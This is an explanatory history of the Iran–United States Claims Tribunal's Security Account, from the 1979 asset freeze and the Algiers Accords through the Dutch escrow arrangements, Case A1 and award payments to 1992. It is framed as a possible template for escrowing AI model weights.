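# The Security Account of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal: a funded escrow for arbitral awards, and what it suggests for escrow of AI model weights

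## Frozen assets, hostages and the exchange of January 1981

Iran and the United States created the Security Account in 1981 so that Americans with claims against Iran could collect awards (binding decisions, usually orders to pay money) from the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal (the Tribunal), a body of international arbitrators that sits in The Hague. The account held $1 billion of Iranian money in a Dutch bank, in the name of Algeria's central bank. Both the account and the Tribunal came out of the agreement that ended the hostage crisis of 1979–1981. The account is also a possible template for weight escrow, in which a third party would hold an AI model's weights (the file of learned numbers that lets anyone with enough computing power run the model) and release them, or access to them, if a stated condition occurred.

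### The freeze and the attachments

On 4 November 1979, shortly after the deposed Shah of Iran arrived in New York for medical treatment, several hundred demonstrators overran the US embassy in Tehran and took 63 Americans hostage. They still held 52 when the crisis ended 444 days later. The demonstrators claimed to be acting on their own, but the US Justice Department, in its history of the crisis, treats the failure of Ayatollah Khomeini's government to respond as an implicit endorsement.

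The crisis became financial within days, because the American and Iranian economies had become closely linked under the Shah. His government had borrowed heavily from American banks and hired American contractors, and Iran kept deposits, securities and gold in the United States and in the foreign branches of American banks. On 14 November Iran announced that it would withdraw all its funds from those banks, apparently because it expected a freeze. American officials had begun drafting a freeze order several days earlier. By one account, a Treasury officer read Iran's announcement on a French wire service at 4:45 in the morning, and President Carter signed the order at 8:00.

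The order blocked all property of the Iranian government, its agencies and its central bank that was in the United States or held by anyone under US jurisdiction, but not the property of private Iranian citizens. It covered dollar deposits at the overseas branches of American banks, which led to litigation in French, English and German courts. Iran responded the next day by announcing that it had nationalised all American assets in the country. The Justice Department puts the frozen assets at nearly $6 billion. That looks low, because the escrow of January 1981 alone received almost $8 billion, some of it interest, and further deposits followed.

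American creditors then added a second restriction to the frozen Iranian property by obtaining attachments, which are court orders that seize or block a debtor's property to secure a claim. The Treasury's first rules had made any such attachment void unless the Treasury licensed it. Later that November the government allowed creditors to sue, but the Justice Department notes that the revised rules kept the ban on judgments and on payments from blocked accounts. A clarification of 19 December confirmed that creditors could obtain attachments before judgment.

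The engineering firm Dames & Moore sued that same day. Its subsidiary had contracted with Iran's Atomic Energy Organization to study sites for a nuclear power plant. The Organization had ended the contract in June 1979, and the firm said it was still owed $3,436,694.30 plus interest. A federal court in California attached the property of several Iranian banks to cover the claim. Other creditors obtained similar attachments, so by the time serious negotiations began, many of the assets were both frozen and attached.

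These creditors held their attachments under licences that the Treasury could revoke at any time. When the government revoked the licences to carry out its agreement with Iran, Dames & Moore challenged the decision and lost. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that frozen assets serve the President as a "bargaining chip" with a hostile country, and that private claimants could weaken his position if their attachments bound him. The Court also held that cancelling the attachments took no property from the firm, because its interest in them had always been conditional. It left the Court of Claims to decide whether suspending the underlying claim was a taking that required compensation.

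By late 1980, each government held something the other wanted and had good reason not to hand it over first. If Iran had freed the hostages on a promise, its money would have remained under the President's freeze, and American creditors were in court to keep it there. The United States would have had no leverage left if it had released the money first. It had already sued Iran before the International Court of Justice, sought sanctions through the United Nations, imposed its own trade embargo and sent a military rescue mission, which failed, all without securing the hostages' release.

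### Algeria's two declarations

On 2 November 1980 the Iranian parliament set out four points for a settlement: a pledge of non-intervention, the return of Iran's assets, an end to American claims and the return of the Shah's wealth. At the request of both governments, Algeria carried proposals between Washington and Tehran, which did not negotiate face to face. The result was a set of documents dated 19 January 1981 that lawyers call the Algiers Accords.

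The agreement between Iran and the United States took an unusual form. Each government notified Algeria that it adhered to certain terms, and Algeria then published the terms as its own statement. This let the two governments bind themselves to each other without signing a treaty or dealing with each other directly. The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the first of two such statements, opens by reporting that the two governments have made "interdependent commitments", meaning that each made its promises in return for the other's. Lawyers call it the General Declaration, and it covers the hostages, the frozen assets and the Security Account. The second statement, the Claims Settlement Declaration, set up the Tribunal.

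The General Declaration begins with two general principles. Under Principle A, the United States would restore Iran's financial position, "in so far as possible", to what it had been before 14 November 1979, the date of the freeze. Principle B provided for ending the lawsuits in American courts, cancelling the attachments and sending the claims to binding arbitration. Other documents set out the working details. The collection *Iran-United States* (1981) reprints two of these with the declarations, a set of Undertakings on how to divide the money and an Escrow Agreement that bound the banks.

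### The escrow at the Bank of England

In an escrow, one party places property with a third party, who delivers it to the second party if a stated condition is met and returns it otherwise. The property is held in the name of the escrow agent, who orders its release. The depositary is the bank that physically holds it. In the hostage exchange, the Central Bank of Algeria was the escrow agent and the Bank of England was the depositary.

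Paragraphs 2 to 5 of the General Declaration required the two governments first to choose a central bank acceptable to both, which would take its instructions from Algeria. The United States would then transfer to that bank all the Iranian gold and other assets at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, together with the Iranian deposits and securities on the books of American banks' overseas branches, with interest to the end of 1980. To allow this, Carter's executive orders of 19 January revoked the creditors' licences and cancelled any legal interest in the assets that third parties had acquired since the freeze. The transfer to London took place on 20 January, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986), and came to $7.955 billion in cash, gold and securities. Deposits in banks inside the United States stayed there at first. Washington had six months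 to move them, and part of them later funded the Security Account.

Once the money was in London, its release depended on the Algerian government certifying to its own central bank that the 52 Americans had safely left Iran. The central bank then had to instruct the Bank of England to transfer the assets immediately. (A certification, here and in the later arrangements, is a formal statement by a named official or government that a condition has occurred, which obliges the escrow agent to act.) The central bank had no discretion and nothing to assess. The Algerian government was well placed to know when the hostages had left, since its own aircraft flew them out. They left on 20 January, and the money was transferred the same day.

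Paragraph 3 also let either side withdraw on 72 hours' notice at any time before Algeria certified the hostages' departure. If Iran gave notice, the assets would go back to the United States. If the United States gave notice, they would also go back, unless Algeria certified the departure within the 72 hours, in which case the money would go out as agreed. Once the money went back, the commitments on both sides would lapse. The paragraph is printed in the Dutch government's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981), an exchange of diplomatic notes about the later Dutch account.

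The asymmetry in these rules fits the risk each side faced. The United States could not use a notice to deprive Iran of payment while the hostages were already on their way out, and a notice from Iran could not leave the money stranded in London. Iran had nothing to gain by letting the deal collapse at the last moment, because failure returned the assets to American control, where the freeze had held them.

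Nearly two thirds of the roughly $8 billion in escrow was paid to bank creditors or held for them. Under the Undertakings, $3.667 billion went directly to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay off syndicated loans, which were loans to Iran from groups of banks that included at least one American member. According to Carter's account of the agreement, in the Reagan Library, this payment also covered the syndicates' foreign members. Another $1.418 billion stayed at the Bank of England for Iran's other debts to American banks and for disputes over how much those banks owed on Iranian deposits. The remainder, about $2.87 billion by subtraction, went to Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank.

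*Dissenting Opinion of Judges Holtzmann, Aldrich, and Brower* (1986) quotes Warren Christopher, the chief American negotiator, on why all the money went through London. Iran wanted back all its frozen overseas deposits, which would have left the banks unprotected. Under the escrow, the banks gave up every deposit, and the escrow agent immediately returned most of the money to them as repayment of their loans. Christopher wrote that this met "Iranian sensibilities without sacrificing substance". The escrow thus settled the question of who should pay first, both between Iran and its bankers and between the two governments.

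### What became of the loan accounts

The parties came to refer to the $3.667 billion held in New York as Dollar Account No. 1 and the $1.418 billion held in London as Dollar Account No. 2. The New York Fed ran the first as the US government's agent and solely at its direction. The Bank of England paid out of the second only when the Central Bank of Algeria told it to, and the Central Bank of Algeria gave that instruction only after Bank Markazi and an American bank had certified an agreed amount or arbitrators had fixed one.

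After the New York Fed repaid the loans on the agreed list, Dollar Account No. 1 still held over $4 million. Banks that had handled the syndicates then began returning money, having discovered that Iran had paid some of the non-American members directly before January 1981. With interest, the balance reached $399 million at the end of 1983 and $485 million by March 1986. The Undertakings had no rule for a surplus in this account, although they gave any surplus in Dollar Account No. 2 to Iran once the banks' claims had been settled.

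This was an accident of the last days of bargaining. Under an American draft, any surplus in the first account would have gone into the second, but the draft was part of a longer technical document that Iran rejected for other reasons. On 20 January 1981 both sides sent instructions as if the rule existed. The United States reversed its instructions ten days later, and Iran withdrew its telex after ten months.

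Iran took the matter to the Tribunal in October 1982 as part of Case A15, in the strand numbered A15(I:G). It argued that the surplus belonged to Iran, that the United States held the money as a kind of trustee, and that Principle A required its return. The United States accepted that the money should eventually go back to Iran. But it argued that Principle A was only a preamble, that no clause obliged it to make the transfer, and that the two governments would first have to negotiate a new agreement.

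In August 1986 a majority of the Tribunal sided with Iran on the main point. It read Principle A as a real commitment because the drafters had called the principles the basis of the undertakings and had written that the United States "will restore" Iran's position. It also held that each account served only its own purpose, so money that could no longer serve the purpose of Dollar Account No. 1 had to be returned to Iran. Both governments had conceded at the hearing that nobody could have meant the New York Fed to keep such money indefinitely.

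The three American judges, including Holtzmann, dissented, calling the Accords a "reciprocal, two-stage deal". In the first stage, the United States lifted the freeze and restored Iran to its earlier position, with billions at its disposal and large debts outstanding. In the second, Iran committed part of that money to its creditors. They argued that Principle A concerned only the first stage, because its text tied the promise to the transfers in Paragraphs 4 to 9, and that the United States had done its part in January 1981. This is a more careful reading of the words than the majority's. Its practical weakness is that it would have left half a billion dollars of Iranian money in an account controlled by one of the parties for as long as that party declined to agree on terms.

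The majority put off ordering payment and gave the governments four months to agree on how much to hold back for outstanding claims, how much to return, and what release from liability the United States would receive. They met three times and agreed to hold back $63 million, which covered the $56.7 million in claims registered by American banks plus an allowance for interest. Iran denied that any of this money was owed from the account but accepted the figure to speed up the transfer. The governments could not agree on the wording of the release.

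By then, armed groups in Lebanon were holding Americans hostage, and the United States complained that statements by senior Iranian officials made compliance look like a surrender to Iran's demands over them. It asked the Tribunal to declare that the award had no link to hostages, and to have the money paid into a trust account pending a further order. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award* (1987), dated 4 May, found no link, partly because of public statements by Iran's prime minister and the speaker of its parliament. The Tribunal refused the trust account and ordered the United States to keep back $63 million plus the interest on it and send the rest immediately to Bank Markazi's account at the Bank of England. The parties could not agree on the release, so the Tribunal wrote it into the award, to take effect when the money was transferred.

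The United States complied, paying about $454 million and keeping about $66 million for creditors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Return $454 Million in Iran Funds*. The transfer came more than six years after the hostages flew home and, according to Iran's official news agency, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), one week after the order.

The two governments ended Dollar Account No. 2 by agreement. In November 1989 they agreed to release $567 million, with $243 million set aside for remaining claims. The account still held a balance in February 1996, when Iran authorised the transfer of that balance to the Security Account as part of a wider settlement (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1996).

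The hostage escrow depended on one event, the departure of 52 people, which anyone at the airport could see. It opened and closed within a day, even though the two governments did not speak to each other. The loan accounts required someone to check sums and interpret entitlements, and they took between six and fifteen years to clear. The Security Account would depend on thousands of legal judgments, and the governments set up a tribunal to make them.

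### The Tribunal

The Tribunal has nine members. Iran and the United States each appoint three, and those six choose the other three and name one of them President. Panels of three hear most of the work, and the full Tribunal can take a case if the President so decides. It has jurisdiction over three kinds of case:

- claims by nationals of one country against the government of the other, over debts, contracts, expropriations and other measures affecting property;
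- claims between the two governments over contracts for goods and services;
- disputes about what the General Declaration means or whether a government has performed it.

The agreement bars Americans from bringing claims before the Tribunal for the hostage-taking itself, or under a contract that gave Iranian courts sole jurisdiction. The claimant's government presents claims under $250,000. Awards are final, and a winner can also enforce them in the courts of any country under that country's laws.

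Claimants had to file within a year of the agreement, or within six months of the appointment of the Tribunal's President if that came later, and the deadline for private claims was 19 January 1982. No deadline applies to the governments' disputes over the General Declaration, so Iran could still bring Case A15 in October 1982.

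## Setting up the account, January 1981 to August 1982

An American who won an award from the Tribunal still had to collect it. To enforce the award in a national court, the claimant had to find Iranian property in that country, and the United States had just agreed to release the Iranian property that American creditors had attached at home. The Security Account replaced those attachments of particular deposits with a common fund that secured every award against Iran.

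Iran proposed both figures that define the fund. In a written message of 21 December 1980, it offered to deposit an initial guarantee of $1 billion with the Algerian government to cover its debts to Americans, and to adjust the guarantee so that it would "never drop below $500 million". The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) reproduces the message and two accounts of how the guarantee came about. Behzad Nabavi, who had led the negotiations for Iran, testified that his government had volunteered it to show that the new regime honoured its obligations. William Lake, a State Department lawyer and one of the agreement's main drafters, testified that the United States had sought security for its claimants. The message does not establish who first asked for a guarantee, and both men may have been right.

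### Paragraph 7, clause by clause

Under Paragraph 7 of the General Declaration, the money came only from Iranian deposits and securities in banks inside the United States. Paragraph 6 required the United States to have these sent, with interest, to the depositary. As each transfer arrived, Algeria's central bank had to order half of it paid to Iran and the other half placed in a special interest-bearing account, until that account held $1 billion. Everything after that went to Iran. Iran therefore received money from the first transfer onwards, while the claimants' fund grew at the same rate.

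It also meant that the account would reach $1 billion only if at least $2 billion came in. If the American banks had sent $1.5 billion, the account would have stopped at $750 million, and no clause in Paragraph 7 required anyone to make up the difference. The minimum-balance rule would not have helped, since it required new deposits only when the balance fell below $500 million. That rule also applied "thereafter", a word that follows the sentences about reaching $1 billion, so Iran could have argued that it had no duty to replenish an account that had never filled.

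The United States transferred $2.038 billion in August 1981. Under the formula, the first $2 billion was split equally between Iran and the Security Account, which filled the account. Iran also received the remaining $38 million, for a total of $1.038 billion. The depositary moved $1 billion into the Security Account and sent Iran the rest, without needing to go through the halving step by step. The transfer exceeded the $2 billion needed to fill the account by less than 2 per cent.

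Paragraph 7 then restricted the fund to the "sole purpose of securing the payment of, and paying, claims against Iran" under the Claims Settlement Declaration. Neither Iran's lenders, who had the dollar accounts in New York and London, nor its other creditors could draw on it. The clause combines two functions that need different amounts of money. Paying awards requires only enough for the next award, but securing payment requires holding money for awards that the arbitrators have not yet made, and nobody can know their total in advance. Iran and the United States later disagreed about how much money was needed to secure payment.

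The drafters dealt with that uncertainty by requiring a minimum balance. Whenever the depositary notified Iran that the balance had fallen below $500 million, Iran had to make new deposits "promptly" to restore the minimum. The account opened with $500 million more than the minimum, so the Tribunal could award that much before Iran had to deposit anything further. After that, Iran would in effect pay each award itself, by replacing what the account had paid out. Its total liability had no ceiling, but Paragraph 7 set no deadline in days for a refill and no penalty for a late one.

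The notice comes from the depositary, which can see the balance. The wording is easy to misread because paragraph 7 calls the depositary "the Central Bank" and Algeria's central bank "the Algerian Central Bank". In 2000 the Tribunal itself explained in a footnote that "the Central Bank" meant the Dutch depositary, but some twenty pages later it mistakenly inserted the words "of Algeria" when quoting the notice clause.

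Under the last sentence of Paragraph 7, Iran had to maintain the account until the President of the Tribunal certified to Algeria's central bank that all awards against Iran had been satisfied. Any money left would then go to Iran. As with the hostages, release of the money depended on a certification to the escrow agent, but the President could not give this one until the arbitrators had decided the last claim. Paragraph 7 included no end date, no schedule for lowering the minimum balance as the number of claims shrank, and no way for either government to close the account alone.

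### The attachments and the Supreme Court

American creditors had attached the money that was meant to fund the account under Paragraph 7. It was still in banks inside the United States, which were now under conflicting orders. Courts had ordered the banks to keep the money available for creditors, but President Carter's executive orders of 19 January required them to transfer it to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which would hold it or send it on as the Treasury Secretary directed. Nearly 400 suits against Iran were pending in American courts, with several billion dollars at stake.

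On 24 February President Reagan ratified Carter's orders and added one of his own, which "suspended" every claim that could be brought before the Tribunal. A suspended claim had no legal effect in an American court. If the Tribunal found that it lacked jurisdiction over a claim, the suspension ended and the claimant could return to court.

Dames & Moore, the engineering firm that had attached Iranian bank property over its contract for nuclear site studies, had by then won the full sum it claimed, with interest. But the trial court had put collection on hold while Iran appealed, and had cancelled the attachments. The firm tried to enforce its judgment in the State of Washington. On 28 April it also sued the United States and the Treasury Secretary, arguing that the President had no power to take away its judgment, its attachments or its right to continue its case against the Iranian banks.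 The district court dismissed this second suit, but barred the government from requiring the transfer of any Iranian property attached in the firm's favour while the firm appealed.

The injunction protected a claim of about $3.4 million plus interest, a tiny fraction of the $2 billion needed for the account. The case mattered because other creditors could seek the same protection. If the firm won on the President's powers, the orders that cleared the way for the transfer would lose their legal basis for everyone. The United States had promised to complete the transfer within six months of the General Declaration, by 19 July.

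The Supreme Court therefore took the case before the court of appeals had ruled. Its scheduling order called for opening briefs by 19 June, replies by 23 June and oral argument on 24 June. The order also let Iran and its Atomic Energy Organization join the case as respondents, which put them on the same side as the government that had frozen Iran's assets. Justice Rehnquist dissented from the order but wrote the Court's opinion, which it issued on 2 July, eight days after the argument.

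The U.S. Supreme Court treated the attachments and the claims as separate questions because the President needed a different source of power for each. For the attachments, the government relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind the freeze. Dames & Moore argued that once the President had frozen foreign property, the Act let him only continue or lift the freeze. The Court rejected this reading because it would have left the words "transfer", "compel" and "nullify" in the statute without meaning. The attachments also depended on revocable licences, which weakened the firm's case.

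The Court held that the emergency powers statute did not authorise the President to suspend claims, and it was reluctant to find that authority in the Hostage Act of 1868, which the government also invoked. It relied instead on past practice. Presidents had settled Americans' claims against foreign governments for generations, at least ten times since 1952, and Congress had passed laws to distribute the proceeds without objecting to the settlements themselves. The Court also gave weight to the claimants' ability to take their claims to the Tribunal. It stressed that its decision was narrow and recognised no general presidential power to settle claims.

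The ruling on attachments freed the money to fill the Security Account, and the ruling on suspension gave American claimants a strong reason to use the Tribunal, since they could no longer pursue the same claims in American courts. No justice would have restored the attachments, but two did not join the whole opinion. Justice Powell did not join the footnote saying that cancelling the attachments took no property from the firm, and Justice Stevens did not join the last part, on the firm's remedy in the Court of Claims.

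### Seven months instead of thirty days

The General Declaration allowed 30 days, until 18 February 1981, to conclude the arrangements for the account. The four banks involved signed them on 17 August, 210 days after the Declaration. The United States made its transfer immediately afterwards, about four weeks after the six-month limit.

Judging by the sequence of documents, the governments missed the first date because the work took longer than the drafters had allowed. Dames & Moore's lawsuit cannot explain the delay, because the firm sued the United States more than two months after the 30 days had run out. Its injunction also concerned the movement of attached money, while the overdue task was to choose a bank and agree on its terms. The Netherlands exchanged diplomatic notes with the United States on 10 July and completed an exchange with Algeria on 13 July. Its exchange with Iran followed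 on 13 August, on terms that differ in several places from the American ones, and the banks signed four days later. The banks' agreement set the depositary's fee but left the Tribunal to decide who would pay it, and the two sides were still arguing that month about who should have the interest.

The Supreme Court's ruling on 2 July may have helped to unblock the last stage, since the first Dutch notes came eight days later and there would have been little point in opening an account that an American court could keep empty. But work on the notes must have begun before the ruling, because they are detailed and needed the agreement of several governments and their central banks.

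The governments also departed from the General Declaration in their choice of bank. Paragraph 2 required them to select a single central bank "immediately" to hold both the hostage escrow and the Security Account. The Bank of England held the hostage escrow, and its January agreements allowed it to hold the Security Account temporarily if necessary, but it never did. The governments chose De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank in Amsterdam, for the Security Account.

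The notes describe De Nederlandsche Bank as "a mutually agreeable central bank", the General Declaration's phrase, and give no reason for preferring it. The most likely reason is that the Tribunal sat in The Hague. With the arbitrators and the money in one country, a single host state could grant the legal protections for both. The Netherlands was going to conclude a host-state convention for the Tribunal in any case, and according to the American note, the rules on the account were meant to go into that convention. The two governments put them in a separate agreement because the full convention would take longer.

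### Four banks and three accounts

The agreement of 17 August, known as the Technical Agreement, put Paragraph 7 into operation. Central banks and their agents signed it, and the governments did not. Each of the four signatories had a distinct role:

- The Central Bank of Algeria was the escrow agent. The account stood in its name, and it could act only within its written instructions.
- N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands was the depositary. It held the money, reported the balance and had no other business. De Nederlandsche Bank managed it.
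- Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank, made the new deposits when the balance fell too low.
- The Federal Reserve Bank of New York signed as the fiscal agent of the United States, which means that it handled the government's money on its behalf.

Placing the account in a separate company, rather than on De Nederlandsche Bank's own books, kept the fund apart from the central bank's reserves and other business, which would have made it easier to show at any time what belonged to the account. Neither the notes nor the Tribunal's decisions explain this choice, but the American notes of July already refer to "a bank" that De Nederlandsche Bank would manage, and the Iranian notes of August name it.

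The Security Account was three accounts. Account A received the money from the American banks and passed it on. Awards were paid from Account B, which received half of that money until it reached $1 billion. Account C collected the interest that Account B earned. The minimum balance of $500 million applied to Account B alone, so interest in Account C did not count towards it.

Under Article 1(d) of the Technical Agreement, the depositary had to notify all the other parties when Account B fell below $500 million, and Bank Markazi then had to "promptly make new deposits" to restore the minimum. Paragraph 7 had provided for notice only to Iran. Now the New York Fed, and through it the American government, would learn of a shortfall at the same time as Iran. The article also made refilling the account a duty of Bank Markazi as well as of the Iranian state, which Paragraph 7 had already bound.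 Like Paragraph 7, it did not specify a number of days for making the deposits or a consequence for failing to make them.

### The custodian's protections

The two custodians, the Algerian escrow agent and the Dutch depositary, were about to hold $1 billion that many people had tried to seize. A creditor might sue the depositary in New York for the money, or an Iranian court might order it to hand the fund back. The Netherlands dealt with these risks in separate exchanges of notes with the United States, Iran and Algeria, each binding only the two states that signed it. The Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, published the American exchange as *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (1981) and the Iranian exchange under the same title in September 1981. The Algerian exchange, also published under that title (1981), is available on Overheid.nl.

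| | United States, 10 July | Algeria, 10 and 13 July | Iran, 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from suit over the account | Both Dutch banks, in the Netherlands and the United States | The Central Bank of Algeria, in the Netherlands | Both Dutch banks, in the Netherlands and Iran |
| The money | Immune from attachment | No provision | Immune from attachment and from the enforcement of judgments |
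| Foreign judgments against the protected banks | Not enforceable in either country | Not enforceable in the Netherlands | Not enforceable in either country |
| Investment of the money | Not in the United States or Iran | No provision | As the Technical Agreement allows |

The immunity from suit covers claims about the presence of the money in the Netherlands and about what the banks did, or failed to do, in setting up and running the account. The notes justify the immunity by the "international and public nature" of this task. It covers only that task, so the two Dutch banks could still be sued over their other dealings. A bank could also appear in court to assert its immunity without losing it.

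Algeria's protection was narrower in one respect. If its central bank, the escrow agent, started or joined a case in a Dutch court, it accepted the court's jurisdiction for that case and could not claim immunity against a counterclaim arising from the same facts.

The American notes barred investing the money in the United States or Iran. This helped protect it from government action outside the courts, which the immunities did not cover. The freeze of November 1979 had been an executive order, and nothing in the notes stopped a president from issuing another. Keeping the money out of the United States would make it harder for Washington to block, and Tehran could not simply take it back if it stayed out of Iran. The Iranian notes omit the rule and instead let the depositary invest as the Technical Agreement provides, but the Netherlands still owed the United States compliance with the American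 version.

The immunity from attachment applied only in the countries that had agreed to it. This mattered because the money had to earn interest, so the depositary would place at least some of it with other banks. The notes extended the immunity to funds "deposited with third parties", but British and Swiss courts were not bound to respect it if the depositary placed money in London or Zurich. The European lawsuits over the freeze had shown that the risk was real, although the depositary could reduce it by keeping the deposits in the Netherlands.

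The Iranian notes also contain two additions. The first made each government responsible for the effective implementation of the immunities in its own country. The second allowed the depositary to use the account, which existed to pay awards, for claims that the parties settled before the Tribunal had ruled, if Iran and the United States agreed to this or the Tribunal so decided.

The banks were immune from suit except where the Technical Agreement provided otherwise, and Article 18(b) made an exception for disputes among the four signatories. If they could not resolve a dispute amicably, any of them could take it to the competent court in Amsterdam, to a court in another country where the defendant had a permanent business establishment, or to the Tribunal. The signatories waived their immunity for these disputes only in those forums and only when one of the four brought the action. One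 signatory bank could therefore sue another over performance of the agreement, but an outside creditor still faced the full immunity.

The depositary could also be sued only in Amsterdam, even where the other signatories would have had to answer before the Tribunal. Neither the depositary nor the escrow agent was bound by a Tribunal decision that "adversely affects its rights or privileges" under the agreement. So although the Tribunal could interpret the two governments' commitments and decide what each owed the other, it could not use that authority to cut the depositary's fee or take away its immunity.

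These terms were sensible for the custodians. They had not caused the dispute, and they would have had little reason to take the work if a ruling between Iran and the United States could have changed their own contract. But the terms left the arbitrators with only limited authority over the institutions that held the money. In most circumstances this would not matter, because the custodians had no stake in whether Iran or a claimant received a given sum and had promised to follow the agreement's instructions.

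In December 2025 the Dutch government's law database still listed the notes with the United States and Algeria as in force.

### Case A1 and the gaps in the agreement

The banks had opened the account without agreeing on who owned its interest, who paid the depositary, or who would compensate the Dutch banks if the work caused them a loss. The governments took these questions to the Tribunal in its first interpretive case, along with a fourth about how the Tribunal should record settlements. The Tribunal answered the fourth in May 1982. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Case A/1* (1982), issued on 3 August, decided the other three.

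Interest was the most valuable of them. Paragraph 7 called for an interest-bearing account but did not specify where the interest should go. Iran wanted the interest paid to it as it accrued. It argued that the money in the account was Iranian property and that any remainder would eventually return to Iran. Iran also read the $1 billion as a ceiling. It argued that adding interest to a full account would raise the balance above the sum it had agreed to leave there, and that a sovereign state could not incur such an obligation without expressly consenting. Iran also pointed out that American negotiators had offered in August 1981 to let it have the interest.

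The United States wanted the interest to stay in the account and be available for awards. It held that the $1 billion limit applied only to the initial funding. Banks normally credit interest to the account that earns it unless the account holder instructs otherwise, and the holder, the Central Bank of Algeria, had no authority to send interest to Iran. The United States also disputed that the money was Iranian property. Iran had a right only to whatever remained after the claimants had received their awards, and American claimants had held attachments on the assets that funded the account before it was created.

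The Tribunal did not think that the text settled the question for either side, so it looked elsewhere. It found no common intention. The two governments had specified the other technical details of the transfers with great care, so their silence on this one suggested that they had never agreed on it. The Tribunal refused to consider the American offer, because a court cannot hold against a party what that party proposed in confidential settlement talks. Banking practice did not help either, because parties to an ordinary escrow would have written a clearer contract.

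The Tribunal then turned to the structure of the agreements. The Declarations had set Iran's rights in its assets against the position of American claimants, who had benefited from the freeze and in some cases from attachments. The Tribunal called the result a careful balance, "premised on maintaining equilibrium between the Parties", and concluded that it should not favour either of them. It therefore let the interest continue to accumulate in the separate account, Account C, until the governments agreed otherwise. When the Security Account closed, Iran would receive the money left in both accounts.

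The Tribunal also ruled that Iran could draw on Account C to help meet its replenishment obligation, and that it did not need American consent to do so. The Tribunal reasoned that this spared Iran some of the burden of leaving its interest locked up and helped the claimants, since the money would go towards paying them.

A worked example shows what each position would have meant. Suppose that a full account earned $100 million in interest and then paid $550 million in awards:

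| | Balance available for awards | Interest held separately | What Iran must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's position | $450 million | None; Iran has already received $100 million | Deposit $50 million |
| The American position | $550 million | None | Nothing |
| The Tribunal's ruling | $450 million | $100 million | Move $50 million from Account C |

After the refill, the ruling leaves $500 million in Account B and $50 million in Account C, the same $550 million total as under the American position. The Tribunal gave the United States most of what it wanted, because all the money stayed in the Netherlands until the last award. Iran gained control over the interest in Account C, which became available to claimants only when Iran chose to move it.

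"Equilibrium" is a weak reason to choose this outcome over the alternatives. Each government could have claimed that its own proposal preserved the bargain of January 1981, and the arrangement the Tribunal kept in place had resulted from their failure to agree. The better argument for the ruling is that it left both governments free to negotiate something else and gave neither an irreversible advantage in the meantime, since the interest could still go to either purpose later. At least one arbitrator dissented on this issue.

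Iran's argument about sovereign consent relied on a rule of "restrictive interpretation", under which an unclear treaty should bind a state as little as possible. In response, the Tribunal noted a standard criticism of the rule, that reducing one sovereign's obligations also reduces the other's rights. It added that Iran was not really losing its property, because the interest would itself earn interest and could pay for refills before the remainder was returned to Iran. According to the United States in a later case, Iran had argued that the account did not need the interest because Iran would replenish the balance as promised.

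A smaller dispute concerned how to divide the depositary's fee. The depositary could not keep any of the account's earnings and instead received $150,000 a month, or $1.8 million a year, which is 0.18 per cent of a full account. The Technical Agreement provisionally split the fee equally. The New York Fed paid its $75,000 on demand, and the depositary deducted Iran's share from the interest on Account B before crediting the rest to Account C. If the Tribunal chose a different split, the escrow agent would correct past payments through a special adjustment account. This arrangement let the banks pay the depositary from the first month without waiting for the governments to agree.

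Iran argued that the United States should pay all the account's costs. The New York Fed had promised in January to cover the Bank of England's costs, and Iran thought the same arrangement should apply after the account moved to Amsterdam. Iran also said that it gained nothing from the account, which existed to pay Americans and deprived Iran of the use of its own money. The United States replied that Iran should pay at least half, because the account gave Iran an efficient way to pay its debts and the two governments already shared the Tribunal's expenses equally.

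The Tribunal decided that the two governments should share the expense equally. The promise to the Bank of England was part of a different arrangement, to which Iran was not a party, and the Security Account had never been in London. The Tribunal saw the account and its own proceedings as parts of one system for settling claims, and the Claims Settlement Declaration divided the cost of the proceedings equally. The Technical Agreement also divided equally the cost of valuing any securities placed in the account. The Tribunal did not think it useful to ask which government benefited more, because each had accepted the account as part of a package that it must have considered to be in its interest.

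The last question was who would indemnify the Dutch banks for any losses the account caused them. Iran again wanted the United States to be solely responsible. The United States proposed that both governments be liable, and that each could recover from the other if the other had been at fault. Iran objected that this would require someone to measure each government's fault, which it considered inconsistent with the agreements.

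The Tribunal made the two governments jointly and severally liable, so De Nederlandsche Bank or the depositary could claim the whole of a loss from either government without having to establish which one had caused it. The Tribunal declined to decide how the governments would divide such a loss between themselves until one of the banks made a claim.

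## How awards were paid and the account refilled, 1982 to 1992

By the end of September 1992, the Dutch depositary had paid about $2.05 billion from the Security Account to American claimants, and Iran had refilled the account more than thirty times. But until 1990, Iran made those refills with interest earned on its own deposit. This affects how much of the good record to credit to Iran and how much to the design of the account.

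### From the award to the claimant

Two State Department lawyers who worked on the Iranian claims set out the payment procedure in 1984. As Selby and Stewart, in *Practical Aspects of Arbitrating Claims Before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*, describe it, a winning claimant's money moved in four steps:

1. The President of the Tribunal notified the Central Bank of Algeria in writing that the claimant had won an award. Issuing and receiving this notice took anywhere from one to several weeks.
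2. The Central Bank of Algeria, as escrow agent, sent a telex instructing the depositary to transfer the money.
3. The depositary, N.V. Settlement Bank, transferred it to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.
4. The New York Fed contacted the claimant or its lawyers, deducted a percentage for the US Treasury and paid the rest.

Iran could contest a claim while the Tribunal was hearing it, but after the award no Iranian official had to approve the payment, and the money was already outside Iran's control. The President's notice worked like Algeria's certification of the hostages' departure in January 1981.

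Deciding a case took far longer than paying the award. Claimants could expect an award between two months and a year after the hearing. At the end of 1983 the Tribunal adopted internal guidelines for its judges to begin deliberating within a week and finish within ninety days, but two of its three chambers then had substantial backlogs.

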